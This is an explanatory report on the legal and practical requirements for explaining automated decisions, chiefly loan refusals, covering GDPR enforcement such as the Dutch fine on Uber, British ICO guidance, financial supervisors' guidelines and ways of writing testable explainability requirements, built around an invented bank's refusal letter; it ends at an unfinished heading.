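Data protection authorities can act for many people at once, as the ride-hailing company Uber found in August 2026. Its software stopped drivers from earning through the platform by deactivating their accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020 and extended the complaint the following year. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,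 investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European data protection authorities (EDPB). The authority found that Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 by using software to make decisions without any human involvement, and that it did not inform drivers sufficiently about automated decision-making, which Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. A company spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews and give drivers opportunities to dispute decisions.

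A perfect letter of explanation to each driver would have dealt with the second finding but not the first. PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." A deployer therefore has to establish that it may automate a decision before spending money on explaining it.

The case is less useful for estimating the fine for a poor explanation, because the published summary does not divide the total between the two findings. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that Uber's was about 1.85%. Uber's earlier fine of 10 million euros, in December 2023, is a better guide because CNIL describes it as a penalty for failing to inform drivers, but Uber is contesting that one as well. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the 7.1 billion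 euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and a German court order two months later that required SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes. None of these decisions depended on whether the system counted as artificial intelligence. PPC Land reads the rules as applying when an output has consequences for a person, so a bank's two-line formula is covered in the same way as a neural network.

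### From legal wording to software

Research comparing the law with available explanation methods suggests that a bank is unlikely to achieve compliance just by buying interpretability software. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European and partly German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and fiduciary duties, which oblige people such as company directors to act in others' interests. They derived the properties that an explanation method would need in each area. These differed between areas, and current methods did not fully meet any area's requirements. The biggest shortcomings were in correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model, and in estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation.

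Different areas of law call for different explanations. A director who relies on a model's advice needs to know how far to trust it, and might reasonably ask for error margins. CK needed to know what had counted against her. A bank could owe both kinds of explanation for the same model, and a method chosen for its risk department could be wrong for its customers.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to make the comparison systematic for the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, which has its own explanation duties. The researchers described each method by a set of properties. A legal expert on the team then sorted the Act's provisions into requirements, noting among other things whom each one addresses and what has to be explained. The researchers can then match each method's properties to those the Act requires and rank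 the methods by their potential for compliance.

This is a sensible way to narrow down a list of programs, but a high rank does not show that a deployer complies with the law. The ranking depends on how the expert translated legal phrases into technical properties, and another lawyer might translate them differently. The paper also distinguishes between methods that extract information from a model and methods that present it in a form suited to its readers, and it notes that legal explanations may need more than causes. A bank could choose the best extraction method and still send a letter that CK could not have used. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) put technical explanations before legal scholars but could not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

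### Rules that are still changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would make clear that they may do so even if a human could have taken the decision. The right that CK won is in Article 15, but Article 15(1)(h) defines the decisions it covers by referring to Article 22, so changing Article 22 could widen or narrow that right.

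Regulators are trying to turn the existing legal text into instructions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published draft guidelines on the right to explanation on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes them as covering the content, timing and presentation of an explanation. The authority planned to publish the final version later in the year, according to its workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

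A bank with British customers has a second set of rules to follow. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has had to revise its guidance on automated decisions. It invited comments on a draft between 31 March and 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The bank's lawyers need to recheck any letter template they approved before the Act.

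## Reading the published guidelines and standards

The judges in CK's case said what an explanation has to achieve and left companies to work out its contents. A bank can get more help from guidelines issued by data protection authorities, standards bodies and financial supervisors, many of them voluntary. The most developed guidance on explaining decisions to the people affected is British. It covers much of what a bank needs, but its staff must still make several decisions about the letter itself.

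### Where the British guidance came from

In 2018 the British government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute to write practical guidance on explaining AI decisions. According to Wired-Gov, a site that carries government announcements, they called the work Project ExplAIn and gathered views through industry roundtables and citizens' juries. A citizens' jury is a small group of members of the public who hear from experts over several days before giving an opinion. Juries in Coventry and Manchester considered stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice, but not loans. Jurors tended to put accuracy ahead of explanation in the two medical cases and to care more about explanation in the other two.

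Hubbard (2019), in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, drew the lesson for the ICO that explanations of AI decisions should depend on context. The guidance that the ICO and the Turing Institute published in May 2020 therefore offered a set of explanation types and a procedure for choosing among them, rather than a standard letter. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) puts the whole text in one document of about 140 pages, including a worked example of a cancer diagnosis.

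The guidance is not binding. The ICO's *Part 2* describes it as good practice and says it is not a statutory code. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* page warned that the text was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. All of that Act's data protection provisions were in force by July 2026, so the passages on legal duties may be out of date. The advice on composing an explanation depends much less on the statute.

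### Six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation. Most can describe the process (how the organisation designed and supervised the system) or the outcome (what happened in one person's case). The last column of the table below applies them to the invented bank and its refused applicant.

| Type | What it covers | What the bank might tell the applicant |
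|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language | Her income and her time at her address were together too low for a loan |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The name of the scoring company and the contact details of the review team |
| Data | Which data the system used, and how | An income of 30 thousand, from her form; two years at her address, from a credit bureau |
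| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | How the bank compares refusal rates between groups |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | How well past scores predicted repayment |
| Impact | How the organisation considered effects on individuals and society | What the bank concluded about refusing people who move often |

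This is much broader than anything interpretability software produces. Feature attributions would contribute to the first row and might help someone investigate the fourth, but the third row needs only good records.

The ICO also gives advice on what happens after the letter. The bank should tell the applicant how long a review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will present the new decision. Oddly, the ICO wants the reviewers to include someone who implemented the original decision. That person will know the case but may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and if the refusal was fully automated, no such person exists.

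According to the ICO, the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected. Much of what it lists under "rationale" is about causes, though, such as how the model's variables and rules turned inputs into an output. One item goes well beyond both by calling for an explanation of how the reasoning took account of the person's specific circumstances, background and personal qualities. The invented bank's formula uses only two numbers, so rewording the letter would not satisfy this item. To comply, the bank would have to let a loan officer consider the applicant's situation. A guideline about explanations can therefore require an organisation to change how it makes decisions.

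### The tasks and who does them

SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* lists, in order, the six tasks that make up the practical part of the guidance. The bank might carry them out as follows.

1. Select the types of explanation to prioritise, considering the field, the use and the effect on the individual. For a loan refusal, the bank might choose rationale, data and responsibility.
2. Collect and prepare data with explanation in mind. The bank would record that the two years at the address came from the credit bureau, and on what date, because nobody may be able to reconstruct this later.
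3. Build the system so that staff can extract the information each chosen type needs. If the model is unreadable, this is where interpretability software comes in.
4. Translate the model's rationale into reasons people can use. "Coefficient of 5 on address duration" becomes "a longer time at one address raises your score".
5. Prepare the implementers, the ICO's name for staff who use the output. They need training against relying on the system too much, and also against ignoring it.
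6. Decide how to build and present the explanation.

Software does part of the third task and can help with the fourth. People in different departments do the rest, and the ICO's *Part 3* covers how to organise them. They include a product manager, the development team, the implementers, the compliance team with its data protection officer, and senior management. The ICO also expects policies and documentation, so that someone outside the project can trace who decided what.

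The order of the tasks is probably the most valuable part of the guidance. A bank that begins by buying software starts at the third task, before anyone has decided what the bank needs to find out from it.

### What the bank still has to decide

Suppose the bank has completed all six tasks and is writing the rationale. The ICO asks it to communicate which "features, interactions, and parameters were most significant", but doesn't define significance. The applicant received 30 points for income and 10 for her address, less the deduction of 12, for a score of 28. Only the deduction took points away, but she would have failed even without it. Her income added the most points, but it was also too low. Staff could justify putting either the deduction or her income first in the rationale.

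The guidance also doesn't specify how many reasons to give. This hardly matters with two inputs, but with 300 there might be 40 that each moved the score by a point or two. A letter that lists three of them is readable but omits most of what affected the score, and people won't read one that lists all 40.

The choice of comparison can change the order of the reasons. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a successful customer who earns 45 thousand and has lived at one address for six years. That customer scores 75, which is 47 more than she did:

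- 15 points of the gap come from income
- 20 come from the address
- 12 come from the deduction

The main reason for her refusal is then her short time at the address. But if the bank picks a successful customer who earns 50 thousand and moved in three years ago, the score is 65 and the gap is 37. Income now accounts for 20 points of that gap, the deduction still for 12, and the address for only 5. Both letters would be correct, but she would act differently depending on which one she received. The fairness explanation leaves a similar choice open. The ICO suggests building trust by proving that people "were not treated differently than others like them", and someone has to decide whether "like them" means people with the same income, the same history or the same loan.

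For a complex model, the ICO has organisations ask themselves whether their explanation tools are "good enough to provide meaningful and accurate information", but it gives no figure or test for deciding this. If a tool names the wrong main reason for one customer in 20, one bank may consider it good enough and another may not, and neither could use the guidance to prove the other wrong.

### NIST, the European checklist and ISO

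Three other documents on the same problem are shorter or more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation). The intended readers should be able to understand these explanations (meaningfulness). The explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough (knowledge limits).

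The third principle separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the model's output, which people often confuse. A model can correctly predict who will repay while the explanation of its output is wrong, or the reverse. The fourth principle would matter to, say, a self-employed applicant at a bank whose model was trained only on salaried customers. The system should pass her case to a person, and an honest letter might say that the bank could not score her. But NIST sets no minimum for accuracy or confidence, so its principles help the bank describe the problem without giving it a threshold for referring a case.

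The assessment list for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group has very little on explainability itself. One question is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and another is whether it continuously surveys users to see if they understand them. Dun & Bradstreet Austria could have answered yes to the first because it told CK that her data had "equal weighting". The second question is much better because the answer has to come from the people who receive the explanations. It still leaves a loophole, because at a bank "users" could mean the loan officers who work with the score and not the applicants.

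In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification. This format has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO uses it for subjects that are still developing. TS 6254 sets out different groups' objectives for explainability, describes approaches and methods that could meet them, and relates these to the stages of a system's life. It is therefore closer to a catalogue for engineers than to the ICO's procedure. Once a bank has decided what a refused customer needs an explanation for, it could use TS 6254 to find suitable methods.

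### What financial supervisors ask for

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and some bank supervisors have detailed guidelines on "model risk", the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews six such documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

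Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but many of their provisions depend on it. The guidelines often state that boards should understand a model well enough to challenge it. They also state that developers should document its logic, assumptions and limitations, and that independent validators should judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under the American guidance, business units should be able to question a model's assumptions when its output does not seem to make sense. These people cannot do their jobs properly unless someone can explain what the model does.

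It is therefore hard to make complex models comply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that deep neural networks can't easily meet a strict demand to explain how a model reached an outcome, because nobody can conclusively attribute the output to combinations of inputs. Dutch supervisors have pointed to a similar difficulty with a rule for models that calculate a bank's capital, the reserve it holds against losses. The rule requires results to be "plausible and intuitive", but AI sometimes produces counterintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates.

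Interpretability software only partly solves this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that its explanations may misdescribe the model, change drastically after a small change in the input, or look plausible when they are misleading. There is also no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The guidelines are stricter for riskier models, and a model can be rated riskier because it is opaque. Explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find somewhat ironic. But it seems reasonable for a supervisor to ask the most questions about the models a bank understands least.

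Models from outside suppliers make compliance harder still. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The guidelines differ sharply on how firms should handle such models. Under Japan's, validation may have to rest on the best information available. The American guidance lets banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models. Under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines, a model is unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. A bank using a score whose workings the supplier keeps secret could therefore probably keep using it in Japan but not in the United Arab Emirates.

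Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' most important finding for refused applicants is that existing model risk guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility towards the customers a model affects. Financial guidance is specific about what directors, validators and auditors need to understand, but it doesn't tell a bank what to write to the applicants it refuses. It may still protect applicants indirectly by helping firms catch bad models.

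The insurance supervisors come closer. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued advice in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It reads almost like a set of steps:

- An insurer could use only simple, explainable systems, or confine complex ones to challenging and fine-tuning traditional models.
- If it does deploy a complex system, supervisors could make this conditional on tools such as LIME or SHAP, while recognising their limitations.
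- Where the risk is high or the tools are not up to the job, the insurer could consider a simpler model.
- Where the desired level of explainability is out of reach, it should consider other controls, such as closer data management and human oversight, and document them.

The association also wants different explanations for different readers, with more technical detail for auditors than for policyholders. In one of its examples, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The explanation is short and easy to read, but it leaves 10% unexplained and omits whether driving history raised or lowered the premium and what the insurer measured the impact against. So a guideline can recommend a format without answering the invented bank's questions about comparison and accuracy.

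### Accepting models that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then allow some models that do not fully meet explainability standards, provided that their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall in explainability is limited.

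In return, the bank would need extra safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, some by outside parties, and automatic mechanisms that halt the model in extreme situations. If a use could seriously affect the bank or its customers, the bank might have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a flaw. Where a model helps set the bank's capital requirement, supervisors might restrict it to certain kinds of lending or limit how far its results could lower that requirement. These are the views of the paper's four authors and do not bind any supervisor.

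The proposal makes sense as a way of managing losses, because a bank can learn from defaults that its model is failing even if it cannot explain why. But a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so her case will not appear among the defaults. A model that refused her unfairly every time would also pass a test of whether its outputs are consistent. In the EU, a waiver from a financial supervisor could not remove her right to an explanation under data protection law, because the CJEU held that a model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain its decisions. The bank could therefore have permission to run a model but no lawful way to use it to refuse people automatically.

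### The FCA's examples

In June 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority repeated that it would not introduce regulations for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It promised to share examples of good and poor practice on several questions, including how firms explain AI-driven decisions. A parliamentary committee had already called for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year.

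The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October, with examples from its supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explaining decisions, which had its own line in the June list, is not one of the three. The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on AI providers, as O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports. That warning applies directly to a bank that cannot explain a score because its supplier won't explain it.

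Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices and to have evidence ready. This advice treats the examples as close to a standard. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) thinks they shed little light on what the regulator expects. Both could be right, in which case firms will face questions about a standard that is unclear to them.

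### Should guidelines be more specific?

The complaint is older than the FCA's examples. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviews policy documents and standards from the EU, the United States and Britain, going back to 2018. That year the European Commission mentioned explainability as a broad aspiration connected with trust. In 2019 its expert group made the first systematic attempt to define explainability, covering what a system can do, what it is for and why it reached its decisions. A 2020 Commission white paper barely mentioned the subject.

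Nannini and colleagues found that policies in the three jurisdictions often relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. They suggest that policymakers saw explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and that there was no consensus on what makes an algorithmic explanation valid or how feasible it is to provide one. They worried that ambiguous terms give organisations a lot of discretion over how they explain their algorithms, which they could use for "ethics-washing", or claiming to follow a principle without changing anything. They wanted policies to address the definition, feasibility and usability of explanations and to hold those who provide them accountable.

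Two years later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still found no commonly agreed definition. American financial regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD defines it as whether affected people can understand the outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there, but they note that NIST's 2023 usage is the other way round. A bank that demands an "interpretable" model in a contract may therefore not get what it wants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also found that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences, though the insurance supervisors now do.

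There are good reasons for guidelines to leave some matters open. A rule that every letter must name the most important factors would suit a loan refusal, but it would do little for someone whom a bank's fraud system has flagged because her transactions lie at a certain distance from other people's. As the ICO points out, she may first need an explanation of what that output means. Cost matters too, and an explanation that is proportionate for a mortgage may be excessive for a small overdraft. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute say the level of explainability should depend on what needs explaining, to whom, how much the use matters and how complex the model is.

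Detailed rules could also do harm if they required the wrong details. *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note on explaining AI's role in lending, found that more information can impair consumers' ability to challenge errors. The effect depends on context, so the researchers recommend testing the material on consumers in the setting where they will use it. A regulator that had required every letter to contain a long list of details might have made refused applicants worse off.

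This discretion is a problem because the organisation that has it also has an interest in the result. The invented bank could truthfully give either income or time at the address as its reason, depending on whom it compared the applicant with, so it could choose the one less likely to bring a complaint. A supervisor who could rely only on a guideline calling for "meaningful" reasons would find it hard to object.

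Context can justify treating a lender differently from a hospital, but it is a poor reason for a bank to explain two refusals of the same loan on the same day differently. Before refusing anyone, the bank could set out in writing, for each product, which comparison its explanations will use, how many reasons they will give and how accurate they must be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest something similar for model risk, where guidelines might require each institution to set acceptable explainability standards for its relevant uses. With written standards, the bank could no longer choose its standard after seeing the case, and the regulator would not have to know what the best refusal letter looks like.

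## Writing a requirement that can be tested

If the bank's written standard for refusal letters reads "decisions must be explainable", the developers won't know what to build and nobody can tell whether a letter meets the standard. Software engineers often face this problem, because customers ask for programs that are "fast" or "secure". They rewrite such requests as requirements, which state what a system must do, or how well it must do it, precisely enough that a tester can mark each one as passed or failed.

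### Explainability as a quality

A functional requirement names something the system must do, such as send a letter. A non-functional requirement sets a quality it must have, such as speed or security. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Kohl, Baum and colleagues (2019) treated explainability as a quality and hoped that engineers would one day certify it by a standard procedure. They noted that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand it.

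*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) offers a definition drawn from a literature review and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. A system is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, to an addressee in a given context, if and only if some explainer can give information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The statement "the system is explainable" is therefore incomplete without an aspect, an addressee and a context. At the bank, the aspect could be the reason for a refusal, the addressee the applicant, and the context an evening at home with no adviser. The same system might be explainable to a loan officer but not to the applicant.

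The explainer can be a person, such as a doctor who tells a patient what a diagnostic program found. Chazette and colleagues concentrate on systems that explain themselves directly, but a bank can have an employee explain a decision by phone if that works better than a letter.

Under the definition from Chazette's group, the test is whether the reader understands, which a bank can measure with a questionnaire. The group starts with goals, derives concrete characteristics from them, and then chooses measures. If the goal is that applicants can catch errors, one characteristic is that the letter lists the facts used and their sources, and one measure is how many readers find a planted mistake. The goals depend on whom the bank asks. Langer and colleagues, whose scheme Chazette's group adopts, distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The deployer may want fewer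 phone calls, while an affected party may want grounds for a complaint.

Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, dispute the usual classification of explainability as a quality requirement. A refusal letter seems to need both a functional requirement that it be sent on time and a quality requirement that it be understood. The label matters because everyone notices a missing function, while a team with a release date can skip measuring a quality without anyone noticing. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adds that explainability depends on supporting requirements. For example, the bank can't tell an applicant where it got her address history unless another requirement makes the system store the source.

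### Ten properties and a drafting tool

The most detailed advice on wording comes from software engineers at Leibniz University Hannover. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, screened 70 papers, kept eight and interviewed three developers, which gave them 24 candidate properties of a good requirement. They dropped three that overlapped with others or concerned something other than wording. Twenty practitioners then rated the remaining 21. Almost everything scored highly, so the practitioners also had to pick their top five and bottom five. After checking the favourites against the interviews and an international standard for requirements, the researchers settled on ten:

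- Unambiguity: the text allows only one interpretation, so "fast" and "appropriate" have to go.
- Clarity: the intent is apparent at once.
- Understandability: everyone concerned can follow it.
- Readability: the sentences are short and the words simple.
- Verifiability: a test or measurable criterion shows whether the system complies.
- Structuredness: the text follows a template.
- Singularity: each requirement covers one thing.
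- Objectivity: the text contains checkable facts and no words like "good".
- Terminological clarity: the writer defines the terms.
- Completeness: the text states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

Correctness was among the practitioners' favourite properties, but the researchers left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. That is reasonable for a guide to wording, but it is a large omission, because a useless requirement can still do well on all ten properties. One example is "When the bank refuses a loan, the system shall print the applicant's star sign in the letter".

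The researchers also built a tool that applies the guideline in three steps. First, the writer enters an explanation need, such as a user's complaint, and a language model drafts a requirement. The model then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests improvements. Finally, the writer revises the draft, by hand or with automatic fixes, and remains responsible for the result.

The tool offers three ways to meet a need: reply to the user, put an explanation in the program, or change the system to remove the need. The third is easy to forget. For example, the invented bank's 12-point deduction never decides an application, so the bank could drop it instead of explaining it.

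To evaluate the tool, six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. At that rate, a bank that writes a dozen requirements for its letter would save about five minutes. Eighteen developers rated the two sets about equally, with no significant difference in how well written they were or how much they would help with implementation. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may explain part of the saving, as Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger limitation is that the participants used the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment tested the tool and not the ten properties.

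One of the worst-rated drafts called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", without saying which parts were difficult or how to check the result. The tool ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably write better requirements, but it still couldn't recover details missing from a vague complaint. In an earlier experiment, *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), participants generally preferred requirements written by people, particularly for relevance and correctness.

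### Asking readers what they want to know

The bank can find out what the letter should contain by collecting the questions its readers would ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a question bank for this purpose in *Questioning the AI*. They listed what interpretability methods can produce, worked back to the questions each method could answer, and added questions about a model's data, output and performance. The table applies their nine categories of questions to the loan.

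| Category | What a refused applicant might ask | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | Feature attributions |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me, as you did my colleague? | A comparison with an approved case |
| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if I earned 40 thousand? | Running the model again |
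| How to still be this | How much could change and still leave me refused? | Ranges that leave the result the same |
| How | How do you score people in general? | A summary of the model |
| Data | Whose past loans did the model learn from? | Records about the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 28 mean? | Documentation |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? | Test results |

None of the nine categories covers whether the bank has her facts right, which may be her most useful question. The data category concerns the cases that trained the model. This gap is to be expected in a list that started from what algorithms can do, so the bank should use the list as a checklist and add to it.

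Liao, Gruen and Miller tested the list with 20 designers and related staff at IBM, who recalled 170 questions from users of their products. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories. Questions about why the system had produced a particular result often ranked highest, while only three questions concerned changed inputs. Refused applicants may rank the questions differently, since they have an obvious interest in what would change the result. The products mostly supported professionals, and the researchers did not interview any users.

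In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the list into a procedure. Designers collect questions from users, group and rank them, work with engineers to match each group to a technique, and then test and revise a design. Liao's team tried this with a hospital's system for predicting events such as unplanned admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. The participant who asked 12 already had extensive experience with AI, so a bank that only counted questions could give the most weight to the applicants who need the least help.

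For each question, the interviewers also asked why the person would ask it and what a good answer would look like. The bank can use both follow-up questions. It should be wary of asking applicants whether they would like more information, because Obaidi and colleagues report from earlier research that people tend to agree to any explanation offered when they can't see its drawbacks. The bank would learn more by giving a past applicant a mock refusal and asking what she would do next.

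Before anyone writes code, the bank could test this with little effort using paper prototypes, by drafting two or three letters with invented figures and watching where readers go wrong. In a comprehension test, each reader gets a letter and a sheet of facts about a fictional applicant, and has to say whether any fact in the letter is wrong, what would have changed the decision, and how to challenge it. Asking readers whether they found the letter clear doesn't replace this test. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* likewise measured judgement, comprehension and confidence separately.

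The loan officer needs a separate set of requirements. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presents a toolkit of explanation methods and includes a loan example. The officer wants to check whether the model's recommendation is justified, while the applicant wants to know what to change. The toolkit's guide leads to a different method for each.

### One company's rules

Some companies settle these questions once for all their products. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, part of the public design guidelines of the German business software company SAP, distinguishes decision makers, people who build explanations, ethicists and auditors, end users, and decision subjects (such as loan applicants). Designers consider each explanation's trigger, timing, recipient and minimum content, among other things.

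SAP also defines four levels of detail. Level 0 has no explanation. Level 1, the minimum for any AI output, is a label showing that AI produced the result. Level 2 gives the main reasons in at most three short sentences, and normally includes three to five factors. Level 3 is a full report with supporting data and performance figures. SAP generally reserves it for roles such as data scientists and auditors, though any user might need it in high-risk cases.

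These limits are easy to check, and the advice on wording is good. SAP prefers explanations that identify the most important factor instead of just listing the factors, and that give actual figures instead of "best price". But most of the rules are written for readers who are looking at SAP's software. One example explains a job candidate's rejection with "their experience didn't match the required programming skills", which is written about the candidate and would suit a recruiter. By SAP's definition, decision subjects don't interact with the system directly, so they cannot click on a label to reach level 2. The bank would have to write its own equivalent rules for letters.

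### Rewriting the loan requirement

The bank might first revise "decisions must be explainable" to "The bank shall promptly send refused applicants a clear explanation." This specifies who receives the explanation and what triggers it, but two testers could disagree about what counts as "promptly" or "clear".

A second attempt reads: "When the bank refuses a consumer loan, it shall send the applicant a letter giving the main reasons within two working days." A tester can now check the deadline but not the reasons, because the reasons depend on which people the bank compares the applicant with.

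So the bank adds a reference group, the typical customer who got the same loan last year. Suppose this is again the customer with an income of 45 thousand and six years at one address, who scored 47 points more than the applicant: 15 from income, 20 from the address and 12 from the deduction. The deduction depends on both income and address. Income leads by 27 points to 20 if the bank counts the deduction under income, but the address leads by 32 to 15 if the bank counts it under the address. The bank could drop the deduction, but if the supplier won't change the formula, the bank needs a rule for assigning the 12 points. Splitting them equally puts the address first, by 26 to 21.

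The sentence now covers too much for one requirement, so the table splits it into several. The numbers are illustrative, and another bank could reasonably choose others.

| Element | Clause | What software can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and trigger | When the bank refuses a consumer loan, it sends the applicant a letter | Detect the refusal and send the letter | Whether other readers, such as guarantors, get one |
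| Deadline | The letter leaves within two working days | Send it and record the date | How long applicants can wait |
| Data | The letter lists every fact the model used, with its value, source and date | Print the list from stored records | Nothing, if the records exist |
| Reasons | The letter names the two inputs behind most of the gap in points, largest first, splitting shared deductions equally | Calculate or estimate the order | How many reasons to give and how to split |
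| Reference group | The comparison is with the typical customer approved for the same loan last year | Work out the typical values | Who counts as comparable |
| Way to qualify | The letter states at least one change that would have led to approval | Search for changes and test them | Which changes are realistic |
| Accuracy check | Each month staff recalculate 200 letters; every stated change must lead to approval, and the order of reasons must be right in at least 198 | Run the recalculation | How many errors to tolerate |
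| Comprehension target | Before the bank uses a template, at least 80 of 100 past applicants find a planted error in the facts | Score the answers | The task, the readers and the pass mark |

The applicant's letter could then read:

> We have refused your loan application. We compared you with the typical customer who got this loan last year, who earns 45 thousand and has lived at one address for six years. Your shorter time at your address counted most against you, followed by your lower income. Under our current rules, you would have qualified with an income of 50 thousand or with six years at your address. We used an income of 30 thousand, from your application form (3 March), and two years at your address, from the credit bureau (4 March). If either fact is wrong, or you want a member of staff to review your case, you can call us.

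Interpretability software contributes to only two of the eight clauses, the reasons and the way to qualify, and with a two-line formula the bank doesn't need it for those either. Ordinary record-keeping can supply much of the rest. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a credit card example, developed with a credit rating agency, in which the system logs which data, people and organisations contributed to each decision. A program then fills in sentence templates from the log. The researchers avoided generative AI because a legally required explanation must not mislead anyone. They put the development time at as little as two hours per sentence, so the five sentences above might take ten hours. That figure excludes the work of domain experts, who first have to decide which explanations to provide, and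 of stakeholders, who have to evaluate them afterwards.

The two accuracy figures in the table differ because anyone can test a stated change by running the model again, but software can only estimate the order of reasons when the model is unreadable. The bank can therefore insist on 200 out of 200 for stated changes. The order of reasons is equally certain with this formula, but with an unreadable model the bank first has to establish what the right order would be.

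How precisely a test measures comprehension depends heavily on the number of readers. If 16 of 20 find the planted error, the true rate among all applicants could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Even if the template passes, at 5,000 refusals a year an 80% rate means 1,000 applicants would miss the mistake, which is a good reason for the phone number in the letter.

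### When the clauses conflict

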